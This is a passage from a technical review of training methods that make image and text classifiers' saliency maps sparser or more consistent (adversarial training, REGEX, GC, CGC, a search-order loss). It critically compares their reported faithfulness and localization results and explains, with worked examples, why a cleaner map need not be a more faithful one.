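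| Dataset and attribution | Gini index | ROS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, input gradient | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.77 → 0.83 | 7.26 → 9.19 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, input gradient | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 0.20 → 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.61 → 0.71 | 4.25 → 4.48 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
| ImageNette, input gradient | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
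| ImageNette, integrated gradients | 0.63 → 0.66 | 5.56 → 5.60 | 0.33 → 0.40 |

Sparsity rose in all six rows, but faithfulness rose in only three. The largest gain in sparsity, on Fashion-MNIST, came with a slight loss of faithfulness, while one of the smallest came with a gain in faithfulness that tied for the largest. The Gini index is therefore a poor predictor of which maps became more faithful.

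ROS got worse in every row, though this may partly reflect how it is calculated. ROS divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores, and adversarial training makes the class scores change less. If training reduced the change in the map to half and the change in the scores to a third, ROS would rise by 50% even though the map had become steadier.

Accuracy fell much more here than in Chalasani and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-10, it dropped from 90.9% to 80.5% with a budget of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Chalasani and colleagues lost only 0.6 points with a budget about a twenty-fifth as large, one step on the 0–255 scale. Their gain in the Gini index of integrated gradients was 0.08, compared with 0.10 here, so most of the sparsity gain may be possible with a small fraction of the accuracy loss.

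To improve stability, the paper adds a block that blurs the network's early feature maps during adversarial training. This brought ROS back down in all six comparisons, though never quite to the level of ordinary training, and kept nearly all of the sparsity. Sixty-five graduate students also rated how well input-gradient maps explained the model's decision, which measures the maps' plausibility rather than their faithfulness. On a scale from 1 to 5, the ratings averaged 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 for adversarial training with the blur.

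### Robustness terms in text classifiers

Words cannot change by a small amount, so robust training for text alters the vectors that represent them. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) presents REGEX, which combines this with a form of saliency-guided training. For robustness, REGEX penalizes the largest change in the prediction that a small change to the word vectors can cause, and adds an L2 penalty on the gradient of the loss. For explanation, it masks the words with the lowest integrated-gradients scores and trains the model's attention to match those scores.

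Li and colleagues removed each part in turn to see which mattered more. The table gives results for two attribution methods on SST, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, and DeepLift compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input. They rescaled sufficiency so that higher is better for both measures.

| Training | Sufficiency, scaled attention / DeepLift | Comprehensiveness, scaled attention / DeepLift |
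|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.39 / 0.25 |
| REGEX | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.52 |
| REGEX without the robustness part | 0.54 / 0.42 | 0.33 / 0.17 |
| REGEX without the explanation part | 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.54 / 0.44 |

The robustness part alone achieved most of the full method's gains, while the explanation part alone gave lower comprehensiveness than ordinary training. Sparsity is unlikely to be the cause of the gains, since an L2 penalty on the gradient has no particular tendency to make the gradient sparse.

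Some of the improvement on other datasets may come from changes to the model rather than from better attributions. On reviews of musical instruments, REGEX raised the sufficiency of DeepLift from 0.21 to 0.82, but it also raised the sufficiency of a random ranking from 0.16 to 0.52. The random ranking hardly benefited on SST, where its sufficiency fell from 0.38 to 0.30 and its comprehensiveness rose only from 0.19 to 0.22.

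## Attributions that stay consistent under augmentation

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its prediction when an image changes too slightly for a person to notice. Consistency penalties use visible changes, such as flips and crops, and encourage the saliency map to move with the image. If a classifier recognizes a cat by its ears, it should recognize the mirrored cat by its ears too, so flipping the image should flip the map. Nobody has to mark the ears, because the training code applies the flip, which determines where each pixel moves.

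### Equivariance

The technical name for this kind of consistency is equivariance. An attribution $\Phi$ is equivariant under a transformation $T$ if

$$\Phi(T(x)) = T(\Phi(x)).$$

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turn this into a score. For a set $\mathcal{G}$ of transformations,

$$\mathrm{Equiv}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{T\in\mathcal{G}} \cos\big(\Phi(T(x)),\,T(\Phi(x))\big),$$

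where the cosine is 1 if the two maps are proportional. They define the score only for models that are themselves invariant, meaning that $f(T(x)) = f(x)$.

If flipping an image doesn't change a model's output, the input gradient flips with the image. Let $T$ be the matrix that rearranges the pixels. Differentiating both sides of $f(Tx) = f(x)$ gives $T^\top\nabla f(Tx) = \nabla f(x)$, and since $TT^\top = I$ for any rearrangement, $\nabla f(Tx) = T\,\nabla f(x)$. Integrated gradients is also consistent if the transformation leaves the baseline unchanged, as it does with a black image. Gradient SHAP, which uses random baselines, produced inconsistent maps even for exactly invariant networks.

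Real networks are only roughly invariant, so their gradients may not be equivariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar tracked a network whose predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training while its gradients lost their equivariance. Training on randomly shifted images did not prevent this. The ripple $0.01\sin(1000\,x_i)$ from the discussion of masking shows how this can happen. If a network has this ripple on a left-hand pixel but not on its mirror image, a flip changes the output by at most 0.02 but can change a gradient by 10.

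If a model is meant to treat left and right differently, a faithful map should fail the flip test. For example, the two-pixel model $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ has gradient $(2, 1)$ for every image, flipped or not. Flipping that map gives $(1, 2)$, so the cosine similarity between the two is 0.8 rather than 1, even though the gradient describes the model perfectly.

It is also possible to make maps consistent without touching the model. For a flip, average the ordinary map with the flipped-back map of the flipped image:

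$$\bar\Phi(x) = \tfrac12\big[\Phi(x) + T(\Phi(T(x)))\big].$$

This average is exactly equivariant for any network, including one with random weights. A perfect consistency score is therefore weak evidence about a model unless we know how the map was computed. *DAVE* (2026) averages over small transformations in this way to suppress artifacts in the maps of vision transformers. Training has the more ambitious goal of getting the network to rely on the same evidence before and after the transformation.

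### Matching one map to the other

The simplest penalty is the squared difference between the two maps, $\|\Phi(T(x)) - T(\Phi(x))\|^2$. Lee and Cho (2021), in *Semi-supervised Image Classification with Grad-CAM Consistency*, added it to the training of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 labelled images and up to 10,000 unlabelled ones. The penalty suits unlabelled images because Grad-CAM can explain whatever class the network predicts. Accuracy rose from 89.6% with labelled images alone to 91.0% in the best setting. Most of that gain came from a separate term that encourages the network to predict the same class for both versions of the image, since accuracy was 90.6% without the map penalty. The remaining difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Lee and Cho show example maps becoming more alike, but they did not test whether the maps became better.

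A network can trivially reduce a matching loss to zero by spreading its attribution evenly over every image, because a flat map stays flat under any flip or crop.

Pillai and Pirsiavash (2021), in *Explainable Models with Consistent Interpretations*, closed this loophole with a different transformation. Their method, Grad-CAM consistency (GC), puts a training image $x$ of class $y$ into a random cell of a 2 × 2 grid and fills the other three cells with images of other classes. The map for class $y$ on this composite $c$ should then equal the map of $x$ alone in its own cell and zero elsewhere. With both maps scaled to sum to 1, the loss is

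$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(x, y) + \lambda\,\big\|\Phi_y(c) - \mathrm{pad}(\Phi_y(x))\big\|_1,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy and $\mathrm{pad}$ fills the three distractor cells with zeros. A flat map now fails, because it puts 75% of its score on the distractors. The method needs class labels to choose the distractors but no marking of pixels.

On ImageNet, GC cut the share of ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map that fell on distractors from 21.5% to 7.4%, which is the quantity the loss trains. The share inside the object's bounding box, which the loss does not use, rose from 54.8% to 59.4%. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.4%.

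Pillai and Pirsiavash also tested attribution methods they had not used in training, on a ResNet-18 with MS-COCO photographs. One was contrastive top-down attention (cMWP), which traces a prediction back through the network's positive connections. Under cMWP, the share inside the object rose from 32.2% to 34.4%, but the share on distractors barely changed, from 74.89% to 74.90%. Even under Grad-CAM, the distractor share fell by only a point on this dataset, where the penalty had a much lower weight, so little improvement could be expected under cMWP. But a map that ignores the class would also put 75% on distractors, so cMWP may simply highlight objects of any kind. None of the experiments included a deletion or insertion test.

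### The contrastive loss

Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, went back to flips and crops and dealt with flat maps by comparing images with each other. Their method is Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), the penalty in the brain-scan experiment at the beginning. Each image $x_i$ in a batch of $n$ gets its own random transformation $T_i$, a combination of scaling, cropping and flipping. Let

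$$s_{ij} = \cos\big(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\ g_j(T_j(x_j))\big)$$

be the similarity between the transformed map of image $i$ and the map of transformed image $j$. The loss for image $i$ is

$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},$$

and training minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda\sum_i L_i$.

- **The map $g_i$** is Grad-CAM for the class that the network ranks first on the original image. CGC keeps that class for the transformed image even if the prediction changes, so that both maps explain the same thing.
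- **The numerator** contains the positive pair, the two maps of the same image. The loss falls as they become more alike.
- **The denominator** adds the negative pairs, which match image $i$'s map with the maps of all other images in the batch. The loss rises as these become more alike.
- **The temperature $\tau$** sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Pillai and colleagues used 0.5.

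Suppose a network gives all 32 images in a batch the same flat map. Every similarity is 1, each pair gets an equal share of the sum, and the loss is $\ln 32 = 3.47$. A matching loss would be zero. Grad-CAM scores are never negative, so the cosine lies between 0 and 1, and the lowest possible loss comes from a perfect positive pair and 31 negative pairs without any overlap:

$$\ln\!\big(1 + 31e^{-2}\big) = 1.65.$$

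On ImageNet validation images in batches of 32, ResNet-50 scored 3.15 after ordinary training, not much better than flat maps, and 2.64 after CGC.

Pillai and colleagues confirmed that the negative pairs are essential. When they used only a matching loss, the share of the map inside the object's box fell to 39.8%, compared with 54.8% under ordinary training, and the example maps spread over the whole image. With the negative pairs, the share inside the box was 71.8%.

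The negative pairs also favour small maps, an effect unrelated to consistency. ResNet-50's last grid has 7 × 7 cells for a standard image. If two maps each cover $k$ cells evenly, at random positions, their expected cosine similarity is $k/49$, or 0.41 for 20 cells and 0.10 for five. A network can therefore lower the loss just by shrinking its maps, so CGC is partly a sparsity penalty. This fits a published example of a red-headed woodpecker, where the ordinary network's map covers the whole bird and the CGC network's map covers the head. The head may well be the most distinctive part, but nobody erased the body to test whether the network had stopped using it.

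The table compares three ways of training ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Measure | Ordinary | GC | CGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.1% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Share inside object, Grad-CAM | 54.8% | 59.4% | 71.8% |
| Share inside object, cMWP | 74.8% | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| Insertion score for Grad-CAM | 0.486 | not measured | 0.522 |

The gain also held on photographs of objects in odd settings, such as a person riding a giraffe, where the share inside the object rose from 51.7% to 74.2%. CGC also improved accuracy on smaller datasets with similar-looking classes. With five training images per bird species, for example, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 55.2%.

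The cMWP row is harder to reconcile with the other results. Pillai and colleagues present it as evidence that the improvement generalizes to another attribution method, but a gain of 0.7 points, compared with one of 17, looks more like a failure to generalize. If the network had shifted its evidence from the background to the object, a second method should have shown more of that shift. CGC may have mostly changed the last layer in a way that Grad-CAM detects, or cMWP may already have been highlighting objects regardless of class and had little room to improve. The insertion score favours CGC, though Pillai and colleagues did not report the deletion score.

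The paper also lists failures, though whether they count as failures depends on what one expects of a map. In one photograph, the map for a Mercedes highlights the logo on a building instead of the car. The map fails to locate the car, but the logo is a good clue to the make, as the paper notes, so the map may correctly show what the network relied on.

### A watermark that moves with the image

Suppose that every training photograph of a horse carries the photographer's watermark, and a network learns to look for the mark and nothing else. Its horse score could be the best match between a template $t$ and any patch of the image:

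$$f(x) = \max_u \sum_v t_v\, x_{u+v},$$

where $u$ runs over positions and $v$ over the pixels of the template. (Let the network also check the mirrored template, so that flips make no difference.) The gradient equals $t$ at the winning position and zero everywhere else.

Like a map of the grey square in Decoy MNIST, this map is consistent because it moves with the mark and faithful because it shows exactly what the network uses, even though the network has not learned to recognize horses.

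CGC would not discourage this network from relying on the watermark. The positive pairs match exactly as long as the mark stays in view, and the negative pairs overlap little because the mark is small and random crops scatter it. The loss could therefore come close to its minimum of 1.65. GC would not penalize the network for this either, because the distractors come from other classes and carry no watermark. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that maps that stay stable under attack can still point to a misleading region. Its method adds a term that pulls the map towards a reference mask of meaningful regions.

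Testing the network on images where the mark doesn't coincide with the class exposes its reliance on the mark. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes a classifier for horses and zebras that learned only a watermark on the zebras. It classified every watermarked image correctly but labeled every clean image a horse, for an accuracy of 50%. The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. *Mark My Words* (2023) examined 20 networks trained on ImageNet and found class outputs that react strongly to Chinese watermarks.

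Relying on a person to spot a problem watermark in a saliency map is risky, because the map can highlight the mark even when the network doesn't rely on it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs: with a watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, with a watermark on half of each, and with none. Only the networks trained on the uneven version came to rely on the mark, and their ROC-AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the class. But all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network. Whether the test image had a watermark explained over 45% of the variation in the watermark area's attribution score, compared with at most 3% for whether the mark had been informative in training.

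The maps resembled the output of an edge filter, which doesn't depend on any network. An edge filter is also perfectly consistent, since flipping a photograph simply flips its edges. A map can therefore be consistent without being faithful, though Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, so their result may not carry over to CGC's maps. The watermark network's map is both consistent and faithful, even though the network relies on poor evidence.

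### CGC on brain scans

Akter and colleagues tested CGC on a task where both problems could arise. They divided the 233 patients into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test set. They kept all slices from one patient in the same group, so no network was trained on slices from its test patients. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the five rounds.

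| Measure | Ordinary | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6 ± 1.9% | 94.9 ± 1.6% |
| Pointing game | 27.2 ± 3.8% | 36.0 ± 4.0% |
| Share of map inside tumour | 11.2 ± 1.6% | 18.0 ± 2.7% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

IROF, short for iterative removal of features, cuts the image into 70 regions and removes them in order of their average attribution.

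The two localization scores rose by about two standard deviations or more. The changes in insertion and deletion are smaller than the variation between patient groups, so I would not read much into either alone, and Akter and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from them. The results for single tumour types are no clearer. For meningiomas, insertion got worse (0.96 to 0.90) while IROF improved (0.44 to 0.53). For gliomas, insertion improved (0.81 to 0.92) while IROF got worse (0.42 to 0.39).

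Both networks classified over 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, but even with CGC only 5% of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the tumour. Either Grad-CAM misses the evidence the networks used, or that evidence lies outside the tumour. The second is possible because the rest of the image can indicate the tumour type on these scans. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* (Wallis and Buvat, 2022) suggests that this comes from radiologists' choice of which slices to include.

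The experiment is limited to one dataset, one architecture and one attribution method. All training runs used the same random seed, so the deviations reflect differences between patients but not between runs. The random crops could keep as little as 8% of a slice and cut out the tumour entirely, and the loss would then compare maps of images that no longer show the same thing. Akter and colleagues also never measured consistency, the one property that CGC trains directly. They show a few flipped scans on which CGC's maps look more alike, but acknowledge that these examples are no substitute for a measurement.

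### Aligning the order of a search

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that GC and CGC are wrong to align Grad-CAM maps, because if Grad-CAM is not faithful, two matching maps need not mean that the network used matching evidence. The paper replaces Grad-CAM with LIMA, a search that finds important regions by covering and uncovering parts of the image and observing how the output changes.

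LIMA cuts the image $X$ into regions and starts from a black picture. At each step it adds the region that most increases

$$\Psi(S) = p(S) + \mathrm{conf}(S) + \big[1 - p(X\setminus S)\big],$$

where $S$ is the set of regions chosen so far and $p$ is the probability of the class that the network predicts for the full image. The first term is high if the chosen regions are enough for the prediction, and the last is high if the prediction fails without them. The middle term rewards a decisive output. The search stops when $p(S)$ reaches 0.7, which leaves an ordered list of regions.

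Training then asks the network to produce the same list for the flipped image. At each step, the flipped counterpart of the region that LIMA chose should beat every rival $r$ by a margin $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \text{average over steps and rivals of}\ \max\big(0,\ \Psi_r - \Psi_{\text{target}} + \delta\big).$$

For example, if the target scores 1.5, three rivals score 1.4, 1.1 and 0.9, and the margin is 0.2, only the closest rival adds to the penalty. It adds 0.1, so the average for this step is 0.033. A second term penalizes the network if the complete list leaves the class probability of the flipped image below 0.7. Both terms apply only to images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, and for which the search found a small enough area.

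The choice of regions is discrete, but once the list is fixed the loss depends only on the network's outputs, so training needs no second derivatives. Fine-tuning a vision transformer took 39 GB of memory, compared with 64 GB for CGC. Jiao and colleagues matched CGC's time of 5.4 hours per pass through ImageNet by using only 16 regions per image, considering four candidates at a time and applying the loss once every 20 steps.

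The next table gives results for two vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes. Stability measures how much the regions found before and after a flip overlap.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ordinary | 93.6% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| ViT-B, GC | 91.9% | 0.14 | 0.427 | 0.100 |
| ViT-B, CGC | 92.6% | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 |
| ViT-B, search order | 93.3% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |
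| ViT-L, ordinary | 92.2% | 0.15 | 0.431 | 0.140 |
| ViT-L, GC | 89.8% | 0.15 | 0.391 | 0.086 |
| ViT-L, CGC | 90.1% | 0.13 | 0.386 | 0.126 |
| ViT-L, search order | 91.9% | 0.23 | 0.549 | 0.021 |

These improvements are much larger than CGC's, and accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. However, LIMA supplied the regions for the stability, insertion and deletion scores, so all three depend on the same quantities that the new loss trains. The test was harder for GC and CGC, because Jiao and colleagues trained them to align maps from Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method, and then scored them with LIMA. GC and CGC did not make LIMA's search more stable, but they may have made the Grad-ECLIP maps more consistent.

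Another problem with the stability score is that it depends on region size. The score is the area common to both regions divided by the area they cover together, and if they cover more than two thirds of the image, the result is multiplied by the uncovered share. Training shrank ViT-B's regions from 55% of the image to 31%. Two randomly placed regions that each cover 55% would share 30% of the image and together cover 80%, which gives a ratio of 0.38 and a stability of 0.08 after the penalty. Two that each cover 31% would score 0.18. Shrinking alone could therefore account for most of ViT-B's rise in stability from 0.14 to 0.27. For ViT-L, whose regions shrank from 57% to 37%, random placement gives 0.07 before training and 0.23 after, and the trained network scored 0.23.

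This calculation is rough, since region sizes vary between images. The manuscript also gives three different areas (31%, 37% and 24%) for what appears to be the same ViT-B model. At 24%, random placement would give 0.14, so chance would explain less of the gain. A comparison with random regions of the same size would have been more informative than the raw score.

The gains were mixed under Grad-ECLIP, which the new loss does not train and which Jiao and colleagues used only for localization. For ViT-B, the pointing game score fell from 0.866 to 0.864, while the share of the map inside the object rose from 0.740 to 0.750. For ViT-L, both scores improved clearly, with the pointing game score rising from 0.491 to 0.559 and the share inside the object from 0.448 to 0.505, but CGC did very slightly better on each.

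Their trials of different versions of $\Psi$ show that localization can improve while faithfulness gets worse. Without the term for removing regions, insertion fell to 0.206, less than half the score of ordinary training, while the pointing game reached 0.922, the best of all versions. That score was high because this pointing game counts a hit whenever the selected region touches the object's box, and the regions had grown to 81% of the image.

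The network's accuracy on transformed images is better evidence that the network itself changed, because measuring it involves no attribution. ResNet-50 gained 0.7 points on rotated images and 0.9 on rescaled ones, and lost 0.1 on ordinary ones. ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, gained 0.8 on rescaled images but lost 0.2 on rotated ones. For ViT-B, the text reports gains on every transformation, but the table it cites does not include those results. The manuscript is evidently unfinished and still contains notes to add quantitative support to one sentence and the name of a metric to another. Its weight-randomization check consists of example maps.

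On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show objects in unusual poses and surroundings, ViT-B reached 36.6% with plain fine-tuning, 39.1% with CGC and 40.9% with the search-order loss. CGC therefore achieved more than half of the search-order loss's improvement without making the search any more stable.

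## Why a cleaner map need not be a more faithful one

The developers of these training schemes hope that a cleaner map will also be more faithful. Ismail and colleagues come closest to giving the full argument, which is roughly as follows.

1. A model needs only a few input features to make its prediction.
2. Attribution on the other features is noise, and noise is an error in the map.
3. Training can remove the noise.
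4. The trained model's map is therefore more faithful.

Ismail and colleagues reason that if gradients describe a model faithfully, irrelevant features should have gradients near zero, and they then train for gradients near zero. But near-zero gradients on irrelevant features don't show that a map is faithful, because a map that is blank everywhere has them too.

### Enough features and used features

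The best evidence that models need few features comes from Carter, Jain and colleagues' *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020). They took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and masked each image pixel by pixel, always choosing the pixel whose removal reduced the network's confidence least, until 5% of the pixels remained. The networks classified these masked images as accurately as the full images, and with slightly more confidence. New networks trained only on the masked images also lost little accuracy, so the remaining pixels carry information about the class.

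Results are similar for larger regions. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that kept at least 90% of a VGG network's confidence. For 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough.

However, a set of pixels can be enough for a prediction without being all that the network uses. The search looks for pixels that keep the network confident on their own, but it doesn't measure how much the other 95% influence the output when they are present. The remnants are also specific to one network. A ResNet-18 classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18 that differed only in its random starting weights reached 25.8% on them. CIFAR-10 images therefore seem to contain many sets of sufficient pixels, and a network may well use several of them at once.

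### Whether noise is error

The sharply swinging derivatives that Smilkov and colleagues describe suggest that much of the fine detail in gradient-based maps is meaningless. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) reach a similar view in *Saliency Strikes Back*. They report consistently better explanations after filtering out this detail, with a cut-off tuned to each architecture. Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST experiment is stronger evidence, because there the gradient highlighted a pattern that could be removed without changing the network's prediction.

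Kim and colleagues, who traced the noise to ReLU units, tried to show the error directly. They covered the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels. The patch carries no information about the class, yet the gradient there was not zero, so they concluded that saliency maps can be untruthful.

This conclusion goes too far. The test of how much attribution fell on the patch used the same patch in every image, so nothing trained the network to be insensitive to changes in it. If altering those pixels would alter the output, a nonzero gradient is correct, even if the patch is irrelevant to the task.

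Some fine detail is also relevant to the task. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered training images imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned each one to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the images with those classes. The whole dataset looks mislabelled to a person, but new networks trained on it classified ordinary test images with good accuracy, which they must have learned to do from the alterations. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods which impose a preference for tidy explanations hide patterns that ordinary networks use to make predictions.

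Whether the grain is an error therefore depends on what the map is supposed to predict. As in the five-feature example of adversarial training, a gradient can correctly predict the effect of tiny changes but not the effect of removing a feature. Deletion tests and BlockMNIST evaluate maps on the larger change, which is also what most users of saliency maps care about.

### The model reads fewer inputs

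Training can make saliency maps cleaner, as the rising Gini indices in earlier experiments show. How a map got cleaner determines what we can infer about the model. In the simplest case, the model has stopped using some of its inputs.

Suppose two features are always equal in the data, such as two sensors' readings of the same temperature. The models $f_A = x_1 + x_2$ and $f_B = 2x_1$ then make identical predictions on this data, but their gradient maps are $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$. If both features are 1 and the second sensor is then disconnected, so that $x_2 = 0$, the output of $f_A$ falls from 2 to 1, while that of $f_B$ stays at 2. Each map correctly predicts the effect on its own model, so the map of $f_B$ is sparser but not more faithful.

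The data do not distinguish $f_A$ from $f_B$, so the penalty determines which sensors the model depends on. A Gini penalty favours $f_B$, whose map has a Gini index of 0.5, compared with 0 for $f_A$. An L1 penalty is the same for both models, since both gradients have an L1 norm of 2. A squared penalty on the gradient favours $f_A$, because $1^2 + 1^2$ is less than $2^2$.

This matters to anyone who reads the map to learn about the world rather than the model, because the second sensor is just as informative as the first but the map of $f_B$ gives it no saliency. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses this choice between explaining the model and explaining the data for Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could become known.

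Assume that both readings are 1 and average 0 across the data. For $f_B$, one version of the method sets $x_2$ without changing $x_1$, so $x_2$ adds nothing and the scores are $(2, 0)$. Another version, which is true to the data, also counts what knowing $x_2$ implies about the prediction. Since $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, the scores are $(1, 1)$, the same as for $f_A$, so replacing $f_A$ with $f_B$ would not make this version's map any sparser. Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the application, and they find that credit risk and biological discovery need different versions.

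### The gradients change and the predictions do not

A classifier usually computes one score per class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_c = e^{f_c}/\sum_k e^{f_k}$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out what happens if one adds the same function $g(x)$ to every logit:

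$$\frac{e^{f_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{f_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{f_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{f_k}} = p_c, \qquad \nabla(f_c + g) = \nabla f_c + \nabla g.$$

The factor $e^g$ cancels, so every probability stays the same for every input. But the logit's gradient changes by $\nabla g$, which can be anything.

For example, suppose two classes have logits $f_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $f_2 = -x_1 - x_2$. The map for class 1 is $(1, 1)$. Adding $g = x_1 - x_2$ to both logits gives $2x_1$ and $-2x_2$, so the map for class 1 becomes $(2, 0)$. This is the same change as from $f_A$ to $f_B$, but here the model still uses both features. At the input $(0.5, 0.5)$ the probability of class 1 is 0.88, and setting either feature to zero lowers it to 0.73, both before and after the addition. The sparse map omits $x_2$ because $x_2$ now affects the probability through the other class's logit.

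The remedy is to explain an output that the addition cannot affect. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, write the gradient of the probability as

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\sum_k(\delta_{kc} - p_k)\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i},$$

where $\delta_{kc}$ is 1 if $k = c$ and 0 otherwise. The factors $\delta_{kc} - p_k$ sum to zero, so anything common to all the logits drops out. In the example, the probability's gradient is $(0.21, 0.21)$ with either pair of logits. Grad-CAM behaves in the same way. As *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves, the Grad-CAM map $E_c$ for a probability, before the step that discards negative values, is a weighted sum of differences between logit maps:

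$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c\sum_{k\ne c}p_k\,\big(E_c^{\text{logit}} - E_k^{\text{logit}}\big).$$

A drawback of probabilities is that their gradients fade as the network becomes certain. In a two-class model with $p = 0.9999$, the probability's gradient is about a ten-thousandth of the gradient of the difference between the logits. Lerma and Lucas therefore recommend probabilities in general but allow logits for methods that suffer from this fading, such as Grad-CAM. They also suggest the log-probability, which the addition doesn't change either. Its gradient is the probability's gradient divided by $p_c$, so for a single gradient it ranks the features the same way. The difference between the logits of two classes is also unchanged by the addition, and its gradient doesn't fade, but it explains only why the network preferred one class to the other.

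Training can lower a penalty on logit maps by changing $g$, since the classification loss doesn't depend on $g$. In a ResNet, the last layer computes the logits as weighted sums of the averaged feature maps, and these weights are, up to a constant, the ones Grad-CAM uses. Adding the same number to one feature map's weight for every class changes every Grad-CAM map without changing any probability. This may partly explain why CGC improved Grad-CAM maps so much more than the maps of a second attribution method, although that experiment did not test for it. Weight decay discourages such a shared component. Adding one does not reduce penalties on the loss or on probabilities, including adversarial training.

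Explaining the loss or the probability does not remove every problem. Srinivas and Fleuret note that a fine ripple, like the one in the discussion of masking, can still distort the gradient of the loss. Shah and colleagues found that their results also held for gradients of the loss, so a shift common to all the logits does not explain why ordinary networks' gradients rank pixels badly.

Logit gradients often resemble objects, which is puzzling if they can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that these gradients show what would make an image more typical of its class, not what makes the classifier choose that class. To test this, they trained separate ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with a term that fits the logits to the distribution of real images (score matching), with the opposite of that term, and with a penalty on the size of the logit gradient. They then replaced the pixels that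 each map ranked lowest and measured accuracy. Accuracy held up best in the networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty, and worst in the network trained with the opposite term.

A more robust network would also withstand missing pixels better, regardless of its map. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore used all the maps to choose which pixels to remove from the input to one ordinary network. The regularized networks' gradients identified its unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This is good evidence that an ordinary gradient contains errors, at least about the effect of removing pixels. But a map computed from another network can't show anything peculiar to the network being tested, so it probably scores well because it highlights the object, which most networks rely on.

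### The map omits inputs that the model still uses

Some models have no accurate sparse map. Suppose a model adds up 100 votes, each $+1$ for yes or $-1$ for no, and predicts yes if the sum is positive. The gradient of the sum is 1 for every vote, so an accurate map gives every vote equal weight and has a Gini index of 0.

Now suppose 60 votes are yes and 40 are no, and a map highlights only five of the yes votes. If we keep these five and set the rest to zero, the model still predicts yes, so the map looks sufficient. But if we remove only the five, the vote is 55 to 40 and the prediction is still yes. Reversing it requires removing 21 yes votes. A person who trusted the map would wrongly expect the five votes to decide the outcome.

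Such a map can come from a search for a small sufficient set, which could stop after a single yes vote. It can also come from the softmax. Let the logits for yes and no be half the sum of the votes and minus half the sum. Subtracting half of votes 6 to 100 from both leaves

$$f_{\text{yes}} = \tfrac12(x_1 + \dots + x_5), \qquad f_{\text{no}} = -\tfrac12(x_1 + \dots + x_5) - (x_6 + \dots + x_{100}).$$

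The map for yes now contains five votes, but their difference, and with it every probability, still depends on all 100.

Making the model itself read only five votes would make the sparse map faithful but the model less accurate. If each vote is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 100 is right about 98% of the time (with ties broken at random), and a majority of five only 68%. In the two-sensor example, by contrast, dropping an input did not reduce accuracy because it was a copy of the other.

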